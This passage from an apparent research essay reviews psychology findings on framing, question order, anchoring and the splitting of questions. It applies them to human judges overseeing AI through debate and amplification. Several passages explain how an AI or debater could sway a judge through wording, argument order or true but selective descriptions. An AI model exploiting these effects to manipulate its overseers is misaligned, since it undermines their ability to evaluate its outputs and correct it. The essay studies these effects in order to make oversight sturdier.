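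People do have some settled preferences. Someone who drinks coffee every morning doesn't need to work out whether they like it. The idea that people construct their preferences as they answer is most plausible when a question is unfamiliar and asks them to trade off several considerations. Many leaf questions fit this description. An official may never have considered how much liver damage would be acceptable in exchange for a somewhat better heart drug.

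Psychologists have proposed several explanations for how a question shapes its answer. The most influential is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, that each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, and that a loss weighs more than an equal gain (loss aversion). A later version values a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25 × x^0.88.

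These formulas reproduce the pattern in the disease problem. If we leave aside the theory's separate treatment of probabilities, saving 200 people for certain is worth about 14 per cent more than a one-in-three chance of saving 600, and losing 400 for certain is about 5 per cent worse than a two-in-three chance of losing 600. The wording sets the reference point, and the curve should then make people prefer the sure option when they count lives saved and the gamble when they count deaths. Loss aversion does not explain this pattern, although people often cite it. In the version about deaths, the factor of 2.25 multiplies both options and cancels out.

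Loss aversion matters more when an option brings both gains and losses. Suppose a new trial protocol would improve the evidence by 10 points and reduce safety by 6, in units that the official considers equal. If the official counts losses double, which is roughly the weight found in a meta-analysis of more than 600 estimates that Kühberger cites, the official will keep whichever protocol the question presents as current. Switching from the old protocol to the new one scores 10 − 12 = −2, and switching from the new one to the old one scores 6 − 20 = −14.

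Prospect theory is less helpful with preference reversals, where the description doesn't change. To explain these reversals, Slovic, Tversky and others proposed that people give more weight to whatever matches the form of the answer. A price and a prize are both amounts of money, so people setting a price pay more attention to the prize than to the chance of winning it. Choosing doesn't require an amount of money, so people give more weight to the probability than they do when setting a price. A related proposal is that people who choose tend to pick the option that is better on the most important attribute, since that choice is the easiest to justify.

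Query theory holds that people look for arguments for one option and then for the other, and that the first set of arguments makes the second harder to retrieve. Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, tested this with a version of the disease problem in which 720 people were at risk. Their 170 participants wrote down their thoughts before choosing between a sure option and a gamble, and later marked which option each thought supported. The sure option got 71 per cent of the choices when the problem described lives saved and 55 per cent when it described deaths. People who read about lives saved listed, on average, 1.18 more thoughts for the sure option than for the gamble, compared with 0.41 more among those who read about deaths. Those who read about lives saved also tended to list thoughts favouring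 the sure option earlier, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Once Wall and colleagues took the pattern of thoughts into account, the wording had no significant further effect on choice.

A correlation like this doesn't show whether the thoughts cause the choice or merely accompany it. Experiments that control the order in which people consider the arguments provide stronger evidence. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) found that controlling this order reduced the average framing effect from d = 0.92 to d = 0.39. Because a good part of the effect remained, the order of arguments is probably one of several causes. If query theory is right, an AI system that supplies the first argument could influence a judge in much the same way as one that chooses the wording.

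### Prices from arbitrary numbers

In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested how much a constructed preference could depend on something irrelevant. They asked students to turn the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars and say whether they would buy various goods at that price, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students then stated the most they would pay for each item. Those with high digits stated considerably higher prices, but nearly everyone still offered more for a cordless keyboard than for a trackball. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because the general level of the prices is arbitrary but the prices are consistent with one another.

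Random numbers probably do influence some valuations, but less than the first results suggested. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that random numbers only weakly affected what people would pay for ordinary goods. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated a companion experiment, in which people named the payment they wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect than the original.

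Numbers affect factual estimates much more. Klein and colleagues gave people a figure that was too high or too low before asking them to estimate four quantities, including the population of Chicago and the height of Mount Everest, and found effects between d = 1.17 and d = 2.42. The difference makes sense because a figure in a question about Chicago could well be a hint, whereas nobody expects their social security number to have anything to do with wine.

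Even a weak form of coherent arbitrariness would make it less useful to test judges by checking whether they rank cases consistently. Suppose an official scores a hundred trial designs and always gives the safer of two otherwise identical designs the higher score. This shows that the official understands the question and applies a consistent standard, but the passing mark could still be in the wrong place, because an arbitrary starting figure could have moved all hundred scores up or down together.

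### What a choice of words gives away

The most important objection to this research is that equivalent descriptions may convey different information. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that speakers tend to describe things by whichever quantity is higher than they expected. For example, people are more likely to call a glass half full if it was empty before. Similarly, someone who reports that 98 in 100 volunteers will be unharmed may be suggesting that this is a good result. A listener who notices the suggestion is responding to evidence about what the speaker thinks. McKenzie and colleagues call this information leakage and conclude that many framing effects are not errors.

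Experimenters assign the wordings at random, so the wordings contain no such information. Participants usually don't know this, and apply a habit that works well in ordinary conversation. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this view in two experiments with 1,593 people. They used sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which implies that boys are the standard. Participants who were better at working out what such sentences imply were more likely to endorse the implied stereotype after reading them. A developer who recruited especially perceptive readers as judges might therefore get judges who are more sensitive to wording.

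If people treat wording as a clue, they should pay less attention to it when they distrust the person who chose it. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested this in six experiments with 1,211 people. They varied whether the speaker was free to choose the wording and whether speaker and listener cooperated or competed. Competition consistently reduced the framing effect, while restricting the speaker's choice reduced it only sometimes.

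The smaller framing effect under competition is mildly encouraging for debate, where judges know that both sides want to win. But competition did not remove the effect, and debaters compete with each other, not with the judge, who may see both as helpers. In amplification, the subquestions come from an assistant that is supposed to be cooperative, so the judge has less reason to be suspicious. Information leakage makes it reasonable for a judge to treat wording as a sign of the writer's opinion, but doing so will mislead the judge when the writer has chosen the wording for its effect.

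Another objection is that the disease problem describes its sure option incompletely. "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. "400 people will die" could similarly mean that at least 400 will die. On those readings, the sure option is better in the version about lives saved than in the version about deaths, and people are right to choose it more often there.

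DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this explanation with 1,697 American adults, who considered scenarios about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual incomplete wording, people chose the gamble 24 per cent of the time when they read about gains and 48 per cent when they read about losses. When both options spelled out both outcomes, as in "200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved", the figures were 25 and 35 per cent. Complete wording therefore reduced the gap from 24 points to 10 but did not remove it. Earlier studies had usually found no effect with complete descriptions, but they typically had fewer than 100 participants in those conditions, too few to detect a gap of this size reliably.

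DeKay also varied which half of each option people read about, and this produced the largest shifts. When the sure option mentioned only the people saved and the gamble mentioned only the chance of saving nobody, people chose the gamble 11 per cent of the time. When the sure option mentioned only the deaths and the gamble mentioned only the chance that nobody would die, people chose the gamble 82 per cent of the time. These descriptions are not strictly equivalent, because readers have to guess the missing half. But every statement is true, so a debater told not to lie could use any of them.

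The effect also varies between people, but selecting better judges is still difficult. Kühberger finds no consistent relationship between framing effects and thinking style, and little effect of numerical skill or age. Working conditions may matter more. In several studies, framing effects were larger under time pressure and smaller when people had to deliberate. People who evaluate AI outputs often work quickly, so the laboratory average may understate the effect on them.

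### Safe plans, risky plans and three ways to judge an output

A leaf question could ask the official "Is this plan safe?" or "Does this plan carry a risk?" The two questions are not equivalent, because a plan can be safe enough to approve and still carry a risk. Nearly every drug trial carries some risk. An official can consistently answer yes to both questions about a trial, but a rule that accepts "safe" plans will approve it and a rule that rejects plans with "a risk" will block it. The combining rule is at fault, and its designer could fix it by stating how much risk is too much.

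Questions that look like opposites are harder cases. Klein and colleagues describe a 1941 American survey in which 62 per cent of respondents said no when asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. A sizeable group was apparently unwilling either to allow the speeches or to forbid them. When people are reluctant to commit themselves in this way, the wording decides the outcome. If judges treated a drug trial the same way, at most 38 per cent would allow it, but up to 54 per cent would decline to forbid it. A majority vote on whether to allow the trial would therefore block it, while a majority vote on whether to forbid it might not.

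Even with a fixed threshold, "How safe is this plan?" and "How dangerous is this plan?" may lead the judge to look for different evidence. According to query theory, a question about safety should first bring to mind reasons for confidence, and a question about danger should first bring to mind possible failures. On the leakage account, the judge may also wonder why someone is asking about danger at all. Both accounts predict a shift in the same direction, although the experiments behind them mostly used simpler questions.

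A separate problem is whether a protocol should ask the official to approve or reject each version of the trial, rate each version, or rank them. Approval depends on where the official sets the threshold for acceptability, which coherent arbitrariness suggests is the least secure part of a judgment. Ranking needs no threshold, but it cannot show that every version is unacceptable.

Answers depend partly on the scale offered. Klein and colleagues repeated an experiment that asked people how much television they watched each day. One group's scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other group's started where the first ended. People given the lower scale were less likely to report watching more than two and a half hours (d = 0.49), apparently because they took the range of options as a guide to what was normal. If a form asked officials how many cases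 of liver damage per thousand volunteers they would tolerate, options from 0 to 5 would probably produce stricter answers than options from 5 to 50.

A shift in weights could also explain why an official might choose the low-dose trial but score the high-dose one higher. Suppose, with invented figures, that the high dose scores 80 for expected benefit and 60 for safety, and the low dose scores 60 for benefit and 75 for safety. An official choosing between them might give safety 60 per cent of the weight, in which case the low dose wins by 69 to 68. If the application states the benefit as a score out of 100 but describes safety in words, an official who has to rate each trial out of 100 may give benefit a little more weight. If the weights are then equal, the high dose wins by 70 to 67.5.

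The evidence for this kind of shift comes mainly from studies of bets and prices, so the size of the shift for AI outputs is uncertain. But the example requires only a ten-point change in weight, and training would amplify the result. A system trained on the official's ratings would learn to propose higher doses, while one trained on the same official's choices would learn to propose lower ones.

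## How the order of questions changes the answers

People's answers to a question can depend on the question they answered just before it, even when the wording and answer format stay the same. Survey researchers call this an order effect. Decomposition can lead to order effects because it splits one question into several, and a judge who answers more than one of them has to answer them in some order.

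### Why the previous question matters

An earlier question can bring to mind considerations that a person would otherwise have overlooked. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a December 2008 poll on whether Americans were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. When people had first been asked whether they approved of George W. Bush's performance as president, 88 per cent were dissatisfied, compared with 78 per cent when they had not.

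An earlier question can also set a standard of comparison. In January 1995, CBS News found that 20 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the Republican senator Bob Dole. A month later, 40 per cent did. The January question about Dole followed several questions about Bill Clinton, while the February one followed a question about Pat Buchanan, another Republican. Dole may have looked better next to Buchanan. Events during the month could explain part of the rise, but unfavourable opinions hardly changed (21 and 23 per cent), so most of the new support probably came from people without a firm view.

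Finally, answering one question can commit people to answering similar ones consistently. The Journalist's Resource describes a Gallup poll of 1,385 adults on affirmative action. People were more likely to support programmes for racial minorities if they were asked about programmes for women first, and less likely to support programmes for women if they were asked about minorities first. Someone who has just backed one programme may find it awkward to oppose a similar one. But comparing the two programmes could produce the same pattern, and survey results alone rarely show which process caused it.

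### Clinton and Gore

The best-known example is a Gallup poll of 1,002 Americans in September 1997. Gallup asked half of them whether President Clinton was honest and trustworthy, then asked the same about Vice President Al Gore. It asked the other half in the opposite order. When each man came first, 50 per cent of respondents trusted Clinton and 68 per cent trusted Gore. When each came second, the figures were 57 and 60 per cent, so the gap between them shrank from 18 points to 3. Moore (2002), in *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects*, calls this a consistency effect.

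The order also affects a verdict that combines the two answers. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) breaks down the responses of everyone who answered yes or no to each question. Of these respondents, 49 per cent said yes to both when asked about Clinton first, and 56 per cent did when asked about Gore first. If each respondent were a judge who approved the pair only when both men seemed honest, a majority vote would narrowly reject the pair when Clinton came first and approve it when Gore did.

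Question order can push answers apart or move both in the same direction, as well as pull them together. When Gallup paired Newt Gingrich with Dole in 1995, Gingrich scored 7 points lower in second position and Dole 3 points higher, so the gap between them widened from 21 points to 31. In a pair of questions about hostility between Black and white Americans, the share who saw widespread hostility rose by 10 to 12 points when the question came second. Support for admitting two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, to the Hall of Fame fell by about 12 points for each man when he came second. A developer who knew only that order matters could not have predicted the direction of any of these shifts.

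### A regularity in the answers

Wang and Busemeyer nevertheless predicted a pattern that holds across several kinds of order effect. For two yes-or-no questions A and B, the sum

p(A yes, B yes) + p(A no, B no)

should be the same whichever question comes first. Putting Gore before Clinton raised the share of people who said yes to both from 49 to 56 per cent and lowered the share who said no to both from 29 to 21 per cent. The total was about 78 per cent in both orders, with a difference of only 0.3 points. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) then tested the equality on 70 nationally representative surveys, each with between 651 and 3,006 participants, and on two laboratory experiments. They found strong support for it.

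The prediction comes from the mathematics of quantum measurement. The model represents a person's belief as an arrow of length 1. For each question, yes and no are perpendicular directions (or, in a more complex model, perpendicular sets of directions), and the probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer. After the person answers the first question, the arrow points along that projection, so their belief has changed before they hear the second. If A and B are now the projections onto yes for the two questions, the probability of two matching answers is the expected value of 1 − A − B + AB + BA. Swapping A and B leaves this expression unchanged, so the model predicts the equality without having to be fitted to the data.

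The prediction's precise success across 70 surveys is impressive, but it is little evidence of how people think. Wang and Busemeyer argue that models based on ordinary probability can reproduce order effects but do not in general imply the equality. Some do, however. Suppose that 40 per cent of respondents, chosen at random, repeat their first answer, and everyone else has a settled opinion on both questions. The repeaters always give matching answers, and the others match equally often in either order, so the equality holds exactly. Under this model, asking about each man second instead of first would raise Clinton's rating from 50 to 57 per cent and lower Gore's from 68 to 61, which is very close to the poll. The model fails for Gingrich and Dole, whose ratings moved apart, but it shows that the equality alone cannot establish a quantum process or rule out a simpler one. Inside Science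 reported that Wang does not claim the brain is a quantum computer.

The quantum model also has trouble with repeated questions. People often give the same answer when a question is repeated, even after another question in between. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, showed that standard quantum models cannot produce both this stability and an order effect. Busemeyer co-wrote that paper, but he and Wang later disputed that answers are so stable. In *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (2017), they put 12 sets of issues to 325 people and reported support for the quantum prediction that an intervening question makes the original answer uncertain again. If they are right, a judge who immediately repeats an answer might still change it after other questions, so a better check of stability would be to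 ask again after several others.

The equality is probably of limited use for leaf questions, which usually come with evidence attached and often in lists of more than two. It failed in the poll about Rose and Jackson, where matching answers made up 66 per cent of the total in one order and 81 per cent in the other. Wang and Busemeyer had expected this, because the pollsters gave background information about each player before asking about him, so more than the order of the questions changed. Inside Science reports that the equality also failed, as predicted, when a third question came between the two.

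### Philosophers and the trolley problem

Question order also affects professional philosophers' judgments about moral dilemmas, even though they have probably thought harder about these than ordinary voters have about Al Gore's honesty. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested philosophers and comparison groups on several kinds of dilemma, including two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the boxcar's path. People who read Push first tended to condemn pushing the man and then judged Switch more harshly than people who read Switch first. The effect was about as large among philosophers as in the comparison groups.

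The order of the dilemmas even seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62 per cent of those who read Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who read Push first. When the orders of two pairs of dilemmas both favoured endorsement, 70 per cent endorsed it, compared with 28 per cent when both orders worked against it. Among people with a doctorate and a background in ethics, the corresponding figures were 62 and 29 per cent.

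A larger study confirmed the effect on verdicts but not the effect on the doctrine. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), the average rating of Switch rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second, crossing the neutral midpoint of 4. The order affected philosophers no less than the others. But philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect was 59 per cent in one order and 62 per cent in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

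Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to reflect on each case by considering arguments on both sides and other ways of describing it, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also did not find a smaller effect among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or among those who said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two trolley cases equally bad was 26 per cent when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers, the shares were 42 and 52 per cent. The subgroups were too small to show that specialists are more susceptible to order effects, but there is no sign that they are less susceptible.

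Expertise may still help with some questions. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. The overall effect was not significantly smaller for the philosophers, but simply switching between "saved" and "killed" changed only the laypeople's judgments. Horvath and Wiegmann doubt that anyone could predict such advantages without testing for them.

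The direction of the trolley effect also matters for oversight. According to *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012), only actions that people normally consider acceptable show order effects, and only directly after one they consider unacceptable. The 2015 results roughly fit this, since the rating of Push moved by only 0.3 points. If the same holds for drug trials, an alarming leaf at the top of the list could make people judge a borderline one below it more harshly, while a reassuring leaf would do little to make an alarming one seem acceptable.

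### Small requests before large ones

Research on persuasion offers a more direct test of commitment. In the foot-in-the-door technique, which Freedman and Fraser made famous, someone asks for a small favour and then for a larger one. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of only 0.17 between using the technique and getting agreement, even under the best conditions. If about half of all people agree, that corresponds to a difference of 17 percentage points between agreement rates with and without the technique. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes a direct replication of the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine. The technique worked in Ukraine but not Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013.

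When the technique works, a pause between the requests may not undo it, since the meta-analysis found no relationship between the delay and the technique's success. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied both the delay and the person making the second request, and the technique raised compliance in all but one of their conditions. Starting with a request so large that people refuse it also makes them slightly more likely to accept a smaller one soon afterwards (a correlation of 0.15). All these experiments concern favours, so they are only weak evidence about how a yes on one leaf affects the answer on the next.

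### One judge or many

Suppose an official scores three parts of the drug-trial application out of 100: the evidence that the drug works, the risk to the liver and the consent form. The application passes only if every part scores at least 60. Judged alone, the parts would score 80, 57 and 62. Now suppose each score after the first moves a fifth of the way towards the one before it, much as Clinton's and Gore's ratings moved closer together. With these invented numbers, the order of the parts can decide whether the application passes.

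| Order of the leaves | Evidence | Liver | Consent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence, liver, consent | 80.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 | Approve |
| Consent, evidence, liver | 76.4 | 60.9 | 62.0 | Approve |
| Evidence, consent, liver | 80.0 | 58.7 | 65.6 | Reject |
| Consent, liver, evidence | 75.6 | 58.0 | 62.0 | Reject |
| Liver, evidence, consent | 75.4 | 57.0 | 64.7 | Reject |
| Liver, consent, evidence | 76.2 | 57.0 | 61.0 | Reject |

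The official approves the trial only when the liver question comes right after the strong evidence. If scores moved apart instead, as Gingrich's and Dole's ratings did, the strong evidence would lower the score of whatever followed it. In that position, the consent form's score would drop from 62 to about 58, and the form would fail.

Giving each leaf to a different judge removes the order effect. The liver question gets 57 every time, and the application fails. But 57 is the score people give when the liver question comes first, and it can still depend heavily on the wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also gave their participants versions of the disease problem. Among philosophers answering their first such problem, 32 per cent chose the gamble when the options described lives saved and 79 per cent when they described deaths. When participants then answered a second problem with the opposite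 wording, their answers were less extreme, apparently because the first version still influenced them. A fresh judge has seen no other version, so the developer's choice of wording has its full effect.

Fresh judges also lack context they may need. How much liver damage is acceptable depends partly on how likely the drug is to work, so an official who has just studied the evidence has a good reason to be more lenient. Some of the rise from 57 to 61.6 could therefore be an improvement. A developer could also show the evidence to the liver judge, but that would bring back some of the influence that separating the leaves was meant to remove.

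Two judges' answers also match less often than one judge's answers to both questions, because one judge may be strict and the other lenient. In the Clinton–Gore poll, 78 per cent of respondents gave the same answer about both men. If two randomly chosen people had each judged one of the men without hearing the other question, only about 52 per cent of the pairs of answers would have matched. Both answers would have been yes in about 41 per cent of pairs, compared with 49 or 56 per cent, depending on the order, when one person answered both questions. Using separate judges would have changed the combined result at least as much as reversing the order did.

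Only some schemes let the developer choose how to present the subquestions. When a recipe fixes all the leaf questions in advance, as in Ought's version of factored cognition, the developer can send them to different people or shuffle them for a single judge. In amplification, a later subquestion may depend on the answer to an earlier one, so the developer can't shuffle them freely, and whoever writes the final answer has seen all the subanswers in a particular order. A debate judge may rule on only one leaf question, but only after reading the debaters' statements, whose order could matter too.

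## How splitting a question changes probabilities and weights

After settling the wording, answer format and order of the leaf questions, a developer still has to decide how many to ask. The official could judge the dangers of the drug trial in one question about side effects, or in separate questions about the liver, the heart and everything else. Both versions cover the same side effects, but people tend to assign different probabilities and weights depending on how the question is split.

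### Probabilities of descriptions

In standard probability theory, an event has the same probability however anyone describes it. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people's judgments follow a different rule, because people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description A has a level of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence for it as the judge sees it. If exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A is

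s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose the official has to estimate the chance that a side effect will force the drug trial to stop early. If "a side effect stops the trial" has a support of 1 and "no side effect stops the trial" has a support of 4, the official will say 1/5, or 0.20. The question could instead mention "liver damage, an irregular heartbeat or any other side effect". This covers exactly the same outcomes, but the list may remind the official of a danger they had overlooked or make a familiar one more vivid. If the three items have a total support of 1.5, the answer rises to 1.5/5.5, or about 0.27. An official told to refuse any trial with more than a 0.25 chance of stopping early would approve this trial under the first description and refuse it under the second. Listing several ways for the trial to finish safely would lower the estimate. If that list raised the support for "no side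 effect stops the trial" from 4 to 6, the official would give the original description only 1/7, or about 0.14.

A decomposition usually goes further and turns each part into a separate question, which should raise the total again. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, state the assumption for a description H with two parts, Ha and Hs:

s(H) ≤ s(Ha or Hs) ≤ s(Ha) + s(Hs).

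When the official considers liver damage alone, "or not" covers everything else that could happen, and possibilities tend to lose support when people lump them together. Suppose liver damage, heart trouble and other side effects each have a support of 0.6 when the official judges them separately, and "or not" has a support of 4.2 each time. Each then gets a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 4.2), or 0.125. Only one of them can be what stops the trial, so we can add the three probabilities, which gives 0.375. The official has now given the same event probabilities of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.375 based on the same evidence.

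Real answers show the same pattern. In one of Tversky and Koehler's examples, people estimated that 58 per cent of American deaths were due to natural causes. Other people estimated 18 per cent for cancer, 22 per cent for heart attacks and 33 per cent for other natural causes, for a total of 73 per cent.

### What doctors do

Trained professionals show the effect too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half saw a longer list that also named appendicitis and two infections. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50 per cent, while those with the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69 per cent. The average for gastroenteritis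 was 31 per cent with the short list and 16 per cent with the long one, although the long list contained no new information about the patient.

The totals were further off when each physician judged only one possibility. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the chance of one outcome: dying in hospital, dying later within a year, living between one and ten years, or living longer than ten. The averages were 14, 26, 55 and 69 per cent, a total of 164 per cent. The situation is similar when a developer sends each leaf to a different judge. This removes the problem of question order, but no judge can notice that the answers add up to too much.

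One possible explanation is information leakage, since people may take a question about an outcome as a sign that the questioner considers it likely. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this might contribute, but the physicians in Tel Aviv knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, so they had little reason to infer anything from the one they were given. The probabilities were also not inflated when only two outcomes were possible. Medical students in Toronto gave the same patient a 78 per cent chance of surviving his stay in hospital, and another group gave him a 21 per cent chance of dying there, for a total of 99 per cent. The problem seems to arise when a question names one possibility and lumps several others together, so "Will a side effect stop the trial?" is safer than "Will liver damage stop the trial?" if someone will add up the answers.

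The effect can change decisions as well as estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses, 20 per cent recommended a scan of her head. When it mentioned sinusitis and four more serious conditions, 32 per cent did. All the students had the same facts about the patient and knew that many diagnoses were possible.

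Changing the response scale is unlikely to stop probabilities from adding up to more than 100 per cent. *Medicine in words and numbers*, a 2007 survey of medical judgments, compared a numerical scale, a verbal scale and a combination of the two. The totals exceeded 100 per cent on all three, and by more when the list of diagnoses was longer.

Evidence that fits several possible answers can raise the total probability people give them. Koehler and colleagues asked 115 people at Stanford to estimate the chance that a student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, given one course the student had taken. These were the only four possibilities, so the probabilities should have added up to 1, but only 7 people gave probabilities that added up to 1 or less. The totals were higher for courses that suit a social scientist, such as statistics, than for physics or French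 literature. A course that fits all four majors equally well should not change the probabilities, since only one major can be right.

Koehler and colleagues explain this by supposing that people think less carefully about the alternatives when the possibility they are judging looks strong. In their model, the support for "anything other than A" is only a fraction w of the total support for its parts, where w = 1 − b × s(A) and b is a positive number. As support for A rises, the alternatives count for less. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) describes a similar result with a murder story and five suspects. Information that incriminated all five raised the total probability of guilt, although there was still only one murderer. Similarly, an application that discussed every possible side effect at length could raise the official's total estimate of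 the danger without containing any evidence that side effects were common.

### Untypical examples

Listing the parts of an event does not always make it seem more likely. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) reports an experiment in which 162 students read descriptions such as that of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some estimated how likely it was that Sarah hated "some types of pets". For others, the question included a typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or an untypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"). Across all the items, the average estimate was 56 per cent with no example, 57 per cent with a typical one and 45 per cent with an untypical one.

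The untypical word had an effect only when it appeared in the question, not when the students had merely memorised it beforehand. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people imagine a category through its typical members, so naming one of those adds nothing, while naming an untypical one shifts attention to a case that seems improbable. Support theory in its original form cannot explain this, because in that form an additional example never reduces support. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern, with no effect from typical examples and lower probability judgments with untypical ones. For example, people rated death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease".

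The variety of the examples also affects how likely people think an event is. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai) reports four experiments with 1,115 people that compared lists of similar examples with lists of varied ones. People thought an Italian businessman was more likely to visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", although both phrases cover all of Europe.

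These results weaken support theory's prediction about lists inside a single question more than its prediction about separate questions. When people judge each possibility separately, their totals have repeatedly exceeded 100 per cent. Even then, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found conditions in which the parts added up to less than 100 per cent, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*. A developer therefore can't correct for splitting by scaling every total down by a fixed amount. Asking the official about "a skin rash, hair loss or any other side effect" might produce a lower estimate than asking about "a side effect", while "liver damage, an irregular heartbeat or any other side effect" might produce a higher one.

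### Missing branches and equal shares

A decomposition can also leave something out. Engineers use fault trees to sort the ways a system can fail into categories. In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a category is missing. They showed people a tree of reasons a car might not start, with branches such as the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems", and asked how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. With the full tree, people assigned about 8 to "all other problems". The researchers then removed three branches that had accounted for another 39, so the figure should have risen to about 47, but it rose only to about 14. Experienced mechanics did better, but still moved only about half of the missing failures to "all other problems".

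Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people might fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust the tree to include everything important. They concluded that failing to think of causes is a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that uncertainty about the branches sometimes adds to it.

Leike and colleagues' requirement that a split be exhaustive is therefore harder to meet than it looks. A developer can make any list of questions logically complete by adding "Is there any other reason to refuse the trial?" at the end. But if the list omits the drug's effect on the kidneys, for example, most officials will probably give that last question too little weight. Judges in oversight experiments have similarly overlooked evidence missing from a tree of claims.

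Forgetting cannot be the whole explanation. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, argue that people who have to divide probability among several possibilities start by giving each an equal share, then adjust the shares too little to fit what they know. Their answers therefore depend on how many categories the question contains, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen demonstrated this in five studies. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject but still present among top experts in decision analysis, whose job includes designing questions like these.

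The grammar of a question can be enough to suggest the categories. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven. In 2003, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich found that people gave higher probabilities when the wording suggested two possibilities. The difference persisted when people had some relevant information. After reading part of a recommendation letter, people gave a job candidate a median chance of success of 40 per cent when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23 per cent when it suggested one possibility for each applicant.

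Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of those studies with 603 Americans. Most of the findings held up, including the one about the job candidate, but the effects were generally weaker. The study of whether people would take a bet did not replicate consistently. In the original, 23 per cent took the bet under one wording and 11 per cent under the other. Ding and Feldman also note conflicting results from attempts to repeat an experiment in which people spread their choices of sweets across bowls. The evidence that splitting affects estimates is thus stronger than the evidence that it affects choices, which is somewhat reassuring for protocols that ask judges only to choose.

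*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a weighted combination of the support for an event and a prior belief that gives each category an equal share. Suppose the official believes a side effect has a 0.2 chance of stopping the trial, and this belief gets 70 per cent of the weight while the equal share gets 30. If the categories are "stops" and "does not stop", the estimate is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1/2, or 0.29. If the form lists three side effects and one category for finishing normally, side effects have three of the four shares, so the estimate is 0.365. If it lists one category for side effects and three ways of finishing, the estimate is 0.215. With a limit of 0.25, only the last form leads to approval.

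These weights are invented, and an official who knew the evidence well would put less weight on equal shares. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a model of how people form probabilities by mentally sampling possibilities, likewise predicts a stronger pull toward equal shares when the judge knows less. But people split questions for a judge when the subject is too large or too unfamiliar to judge as a whole.

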